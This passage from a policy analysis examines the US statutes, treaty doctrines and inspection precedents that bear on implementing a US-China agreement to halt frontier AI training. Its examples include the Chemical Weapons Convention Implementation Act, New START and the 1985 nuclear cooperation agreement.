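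| Entity List | Software sent to a listed Chinese institute | Licence |
| Limits on helping foreign security services | Training for inspectors who belong to one | Licence, or new law |
| Section 889 | Huawei's part in the gateway | Waiver by the Director of National Intelligence |
| Section 5949 | SMIC's chip in the path of the agency's data | Waiver by one of five officials |
| Visa rules | Inspectors who come to see controlled technology | Export licence beforehand, or a Homeland Security waiver |
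| Trade Secrets Act | Federal officials who pass the company's confidential data to China | The company's consent, or new law |
| Fourth Amendment | Entry against the owner's wishes | New law with a warrant procedure |

The last two rows are not specific to China. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority, whoever receives it. The Fourth Amendment limits searches of private property. The table omits the 1999 limits on military contacts and the bar on entering weapons laboratories because the site is commercial and the inspectors are civilians.

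Better planning would avoid many of the obstacles in the table. The engineers could publish the gateway's design, pay for the work with private money, choose an unsubsidised chip maker and leave out Huawei, and the Treasury could plan the visit instead of OSTP. The team would still need visas, a licence for whatever the inspectors learned about the servers, and a waiver for the SMIC chip if China insisted on using one. Officials in several departments could grant all of these without a vote in Congress, but any of them could also refuse, and a later administration could stop granting them. Official approval would not be enough if the owner objected to the visit or to sharing the results.

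### How a new law displaces an old one

Congress can remove a bar by repealing it or writing an exception. A treaty can sometimes do the same. The Constitution gives statutes and treaties equal rank, so courts apply the later one when they conflict. The Supreme Court used this last-in-time rule in 1889 to uphold a statute that kept Chinese labourers from returning to the United States, although earlier treaties with China had promised that they could.

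Under the same rule, a later treaty can also override an earlier statute. In 1930 the Coast Guard seized a British ship, the *Mazel Tov*, which was carrying liquor about 11 miles off Massachusetts. A 1922 statute let officers board ships within 12 miles of the coast, but a 1924 treaty with Britain limited this to the distance the ship could sail in an hour, which was about 10 miles for the *Mazel Tov*. The Supreme Court held in *Cook v. United States* (1933) that the treaty had displaced the statute for British ships. Congress had re-enacted the boarding law in 1930, but the Court found that repeating the old words did not show a clear intention to override the treaty.

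The same question would arise every year with the Wolf Amendment, because each renewal would be newer than a halt treaty. Under *Cook*, a renewal that merely copied the old text might leave the treaty's obligations in force. But the amendment withholds money, and a treaty probably cannot supply it.

A treaty displaces a statute only if it is self-executing, meaning that courts can apply it without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the treaty obligation was not self-executing. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death and had not told him that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required it to. The International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor Bush's order bound Texas,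 which executed Medellín that August. In the UN Charter, the United States had agreed to comply with the international court's decisions, but the justices read this as a promise of future action by the government rather than a rule for judges to apply.

MIRI's draft treaty requires each party to enact or amend laws where needed. Courts would probably read such articles as promises to legislate. Negotiators could write other articles as rules that apply directly, such as one allowing named inspectors to enter declared sites. The Senate could still declare, when giving its consent, that the treaty was not self-executing.

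Congress and the executive branch have long held that spending requires an appropriation passed by both houses, even under a self-executing treaty. Courts also generally accept that a treaty cannot by itself make conduct a crime. If two-thirds of the Senate approved a halt treaty, Congress would therefore still have to pass legislation to fund inspectors' salaries and to set criminal penalties for companies that secretly trained forbidden models.

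Since the House has to vote anyway, a President might prefer to ask both houses to approve the agreement by statute. Congress did this in 1972 for the first agreement limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles. A statute usually needs 60 Senate votes, compared with 67 for a treaty if every senator votes. One bill could approve the agreement, change the conflicting laws and create the penalties.

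### What Congress enacted for chemical plants and nuclear sites

The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. The treaty bound the United States, but federal officials had no procedure for taking international inspectors into a private factory whose owner objected. Congress provided one 18 months later in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, part of a large spending law. The Commerce Department then had to write regulations, so inspections of American companies did not begin until 2000.

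Under the 1998 act, officials first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can seek an administrative warrant, which requires no evidence of wrongdoing. The Supreme Court accepted such warrants for businesses in 1978, provided that officials chose the site under a neutral plan. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Refusing an authorised inspection can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day and up to a year in prison.

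The act also applied to people whom the treaty did not bind directly. It made developing, possessing or using a chemical weapon a federal crime, and required companies to keep records and report on the chemicals they handled. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team. Employees of the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not accompany it, presumably to reassure owners that a treaty visit will not become a search for other offences.

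Congress worried about industrial espionage, so a company can sue the United States if an inspector takes or reveals its secrets. Once the company makes a plausible case, the government must disprove it. Officials and international inspectors who wrongfully disclose confidential business information can go to prison for up to five years. No sample may leave the country for analysis. The President may also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Arms control specialists objected that the Convention gives no such right, and that other countries could claim it too.

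Eight years later Congress passed a similar law for nuclear sites, the *United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act*. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information about civilian nuclear work and wider access to it. The United States accepted it voluntarily to encourage countries without nuclear weapons to do the same. Like the earlier law, the act uses consent and administrative warrants. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, lets officials choose a site based on evidence of a false report or under a plan with "specific neutral criteria". If the IAEA gives two hours' notice or less, officials may enter without consent or a warrant as far as the Fourth Amendment permits.

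The 2006 law protects military secrets by excluding whole sites. The government may not declare any Defense or Energy Department site of "direct national security significance" or open it to inspection under the protocol. The President must also send Congress its list of sites to declare 60 days before giving it to the IAEA. American and IAEA officials signed the protocol in June 1998, and George W. Bush issued the executive order to carry out the law in February 2008. The protocol took effect in January 2009, more than ten years after the signing.

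### Immunity for inspectors

Inspectors also need protection from the host country's police, who could otherwise arrest them or search their papers. The State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol*, part of the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, gave American and Soviet inspectors the same personal inviolability as diplomats.

START was due to expire on 5 December 2009 with no successor ready. A month before, Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced a bill to continue inspectors' immunities. It would have let the President grant them to Russian officials as long as Moscow did the same for Americans. Lugar (2009) told the Senate in *START Treaty Inspections Legislation* that Americans had carried out more than 600 inspections under the treaty and Russians more than 400. He argued that without the bill, it was unclear how the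 United States could let Russian inspectors in, and therefore how it could carry out its own inspections.

The Washington Times (2009) reported that the Obama administration replied that it did not need legislation, and the bill died on the Senate calendar, according to LegiScan. A year later, a senator noted in the Congressional Record (2010) that no American inspectors had been in Russia since the treaty expired. Their absence doesn't settle whether Lugar was right about the statute, because the two governments also had no binding agreement on inspections.

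New START, the successor to START, restored nuclear inspections in 2011. The treaty itself granted inspectors their immunities, and Congress passed no separate inspection law like the one for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Doing without such a law was easier than it would be for AI, because the inspectors went mainly to military bases, where the government did not need a private owner's permission.

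*New START ABA*, the treaty's article-by-article analysis, explains how inspectors and their equipment entered the host country. Each country listed up to 300 inspectors. The other could object to a person only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal conviction, an indictment in the host country or an earlier expulsion. The host supplied visas for the whole list in advance so that it could not hold up a particular visit by delaying the paperwork. Escorts could examine the inspectors' equipment each time it entered the country, but they had to presume that any model on the agreed equipment list was harmless unless they suspected that someone had modified it.

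These rights lasted only as long as both governments honoured them. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach for refusing to admit inspectors, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty the next month, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement*.

### The clauses an AI statute would need

Congress could copy much of this, but several clauses would not work for data centres without changes. A statute for a halt agreement would have to do at least the following:

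1. Approve the agreement and put one department in charge. The 1998 act required the President to choose the State Department and had it coordinate with Commerce, Defense, Energy and Justice. An AI statute would also need to let the lead department settle the licences and waivers that now belong to separate officials.

2. Exempt work under the agreement from named bars, including the Wolf Amendment, sections 889 and 5949 and the CHIPS Act research condition. The exemption should continue to apply when Congress renews a rider, unless the new text expressly ends it. A later Congress could still end it, but probably not by accident.

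3. Authorise exports of listed information to listed inspectors, and delivery of the results to both governments. The 1998 act already lets officials pass confidential business information to the international inspectors and to other treaty members. An annex of approved monitors, like New START's list of equipment, could cover the devices. Anything outside the lists would remain under ordinary export law.

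4. Provide for permanent monitoring as well as visits. The chemical and nuclear laws require a new notice for each inspection, while MIRI's draft has cameras and meters running all year. Congress could make monitoring a condition of a licence to operate a large chip cluster. Companies might challenge this under the Fourth Amendment, because the Supreme Court has let officials inspect without a warrant in only a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales.

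5. Set a standard for challenge inspections. If Congress required probable cause, as in the 1998 act, Beijing might have to reveal how it learned of a secret cluster before an American judge would issue the warrant. A lower standard would make searches easier to challenge in court.

6. List the records that inspectors may see. Both existing laws exclude "research data" unless the international agreement requires them. At an AI company that exclusion could cover the training logs and code that inspectors most need, so the agreement would have to require those expressly. The statute could still exclude model weights and customers' data.

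7. Keep raw records in the country, as the 1998 act does with chemical samples. In the scheme that Cankaya and colleagues propose, the secure facility that reruns a company's work would then have to be on American soil, and only the hashes and the verdict would go to Beijing. China would presumably demand the same for its companies.

8. Compensate companies for leaks without making one leak fatal to the agreement. The 1998 act requires at least five years of sanctions on a government that knowingly helps someone to reveal American business secrets, though the President can waive them. Automatic sanctions on China would be a strange penalty in a two-country agreement, since they could drive out the only other party.

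9. Grant the inspectors immunity and decide how freely the President may reject them. Under the 1998 act the President may object to anyone who seems a risk to national security or to the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the decision. Almost any capable Chinese AI engineer would fit that description. New START's narrow grounds would suit a two-country agreement better, but they would admit people whom the FBI suspected of spying.

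10. Create precise criminal offences. The 1998 act copied the Convention's very broad definition of a chemical weapon, and prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court refused in 2014 to apply the act to such a local crime. An offence of exceeding a stated amount of training computation without approval would be clearer than one of developing "dangerous AI".

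11. Appropriate money. The 2006 law only authorised "such sums as may be necessary", which permits the appropriations committees to provide funds but doesn't make them do so.

The national security exclusion would be the hardest clause to write. The 2006 law can exclude American weapons sites with little harm to its purpose, because the United States openly has nuclear weapons and the IAEA is not trying to make it give them up. Under a halt agreement, however, an excluded military data centre could train a model that the agreement forbids. Congress would have to accept at least some monitoring of computers like El Capitan, perhaps by sealed devices, or China could reasonably exclude its own largest clusters.

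Congress would also have to decide whether the government could make accepting inspectors a condition of federal contracts. The 1998 act forbids the government to make companies give up constitutional rights to win a contract. If the new law had no such clause, officials might impose this condition on cloud suppliers. Most of the largest data centre owners would probably agree, but a company with no federal customers could still refuse.

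### The agreement that waited twelve years

Congress could also pass the statute but attach conditions that delay its effect, as it did with an earlier technology agreement with China. In July 1985 the two governments signed an agreement on civilian nuclear energy, which would have let American companies sell reactors to China. Because both countries already had nuclear weapons, the agreement did not require international inspections of what the United States supplied. Instead, it provided for "mutually acceptable arrangements" for visits and exchanges of information, which the two sides had not yet worked out.

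Congress approved the agreement that December and it formally entered into force. But the approving resolution blocked nuclear exports until the President certified that the arrangements would be effective in ensuring peaceful use, that China had provided more information about its nuclear non-proliferation policy, and that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons in ways that US law penalised. Congress added a further suspension after the Tiananmen Square killings. Bill Clinton became the first President to make the certifications in January 1998, and cooperation could begin that March.

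People who see the conditions as a safeguard can cite the steps China took in the meantime. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities outside international inspection, and issued rules on nuclear exports in 1997. It also assured Washington that it would not start new nuclear projects with Iran. The prospect of American reactors probably helped, since China took several of these steps while Clinton's officials were offering to put the agreement into effect. Without the conditions, a President eager for a successful summit might have accepted weaker commitments.

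Critics see Congress's conditions on nuclear cooperation with China as an obstacle that mostly hurt American industry. French, Canadian and Russian companies won reactor contracts in China while American manufacturers waited. The conditions also did not stop a Chinese company from selling Pakistan magnets for uranium enrichment equipment in the mid-1990s. Congress added demands after the Tiananmen crackdown, which gave Beijing reason to doubt that meeting the original ones would be enough.

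Both sides are partly right about the nuclear agreement, but delay would do far more damage to a halt than it did to nuclear cooperation. The United States lost some reactor sales while it waited for China to change its export policy. If inspectors had to wait even two years for a certification, companies in both countries could use that time to train the models the agreement is meant to prevent.

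Meeting conditions need not take that long. In *The New START Treaty* (2010), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approving the treaty with ten conditions. One required the President to certify, before the treaty took effect and every year afterwards, that the United States could effectively monitor Russian compliance. New START entered into force about six weeks after the Senate's vote. The President could make that certification from what American agencies already knew, whereas the 1985 conditions depended largely on changes in Chinese policy.

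Congress could draw the same distinction in a halt statute, letting chip registers and trial inspections begin at once but requiring evidence of Chinese compliance before the United States gave up something valuable, such as its limits on chip sales. That would preserve some leverage without delaying the checks that produce the evidence.

### Whether an international body would avoid the bars

An international organisation could run the Texas inspection instead of the two governments. This would help most with the Wolf Amendment, whose restrictions, apart from a ban on hosting official Chinese visitors, cover only bilateral work. The inspectors' immunity would also be simpler to arrange, because a 1945 statute lets the President grant immunities to an international organisation by executive order. The statute applies only if the United States belongs to the organisation under a treaty or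 an act of Congress.

The procurement bans would become only a little easier to comply with. Even if the organisation owned the gateway, the agency's data would still pass through the SMIC chip, and the data centre's owner might still be "using" Huawei equipment. The bar on entering weapons laboratories exempts IAEA inspections, but that exemption would not automatically cover a new AI organisation.

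Export law would apply in much the same way to an international organisation, because it too is a foreign person. If the organisation shared what it received with China, as it would under MIRI's draft, the Commerce Department would have good reason to treat a disclosure to it as an export to China. Inspectors from Switzerland or Singapore might get licences and visas more easily than Chinese inspectors, but China would have to trust their reports.

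The conditions on research money and chip subsidies depend on the Chinese partner, so they would still apply to the same engineers. The budget office's proposed grant rule would also apply to them.

An international body would also have no power of its own to enter the building. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention had more than 100 member countries when Congress passed the 1998 act, but its inspectors still needed a warrant from an American judge to enter a factory if the owner refused.
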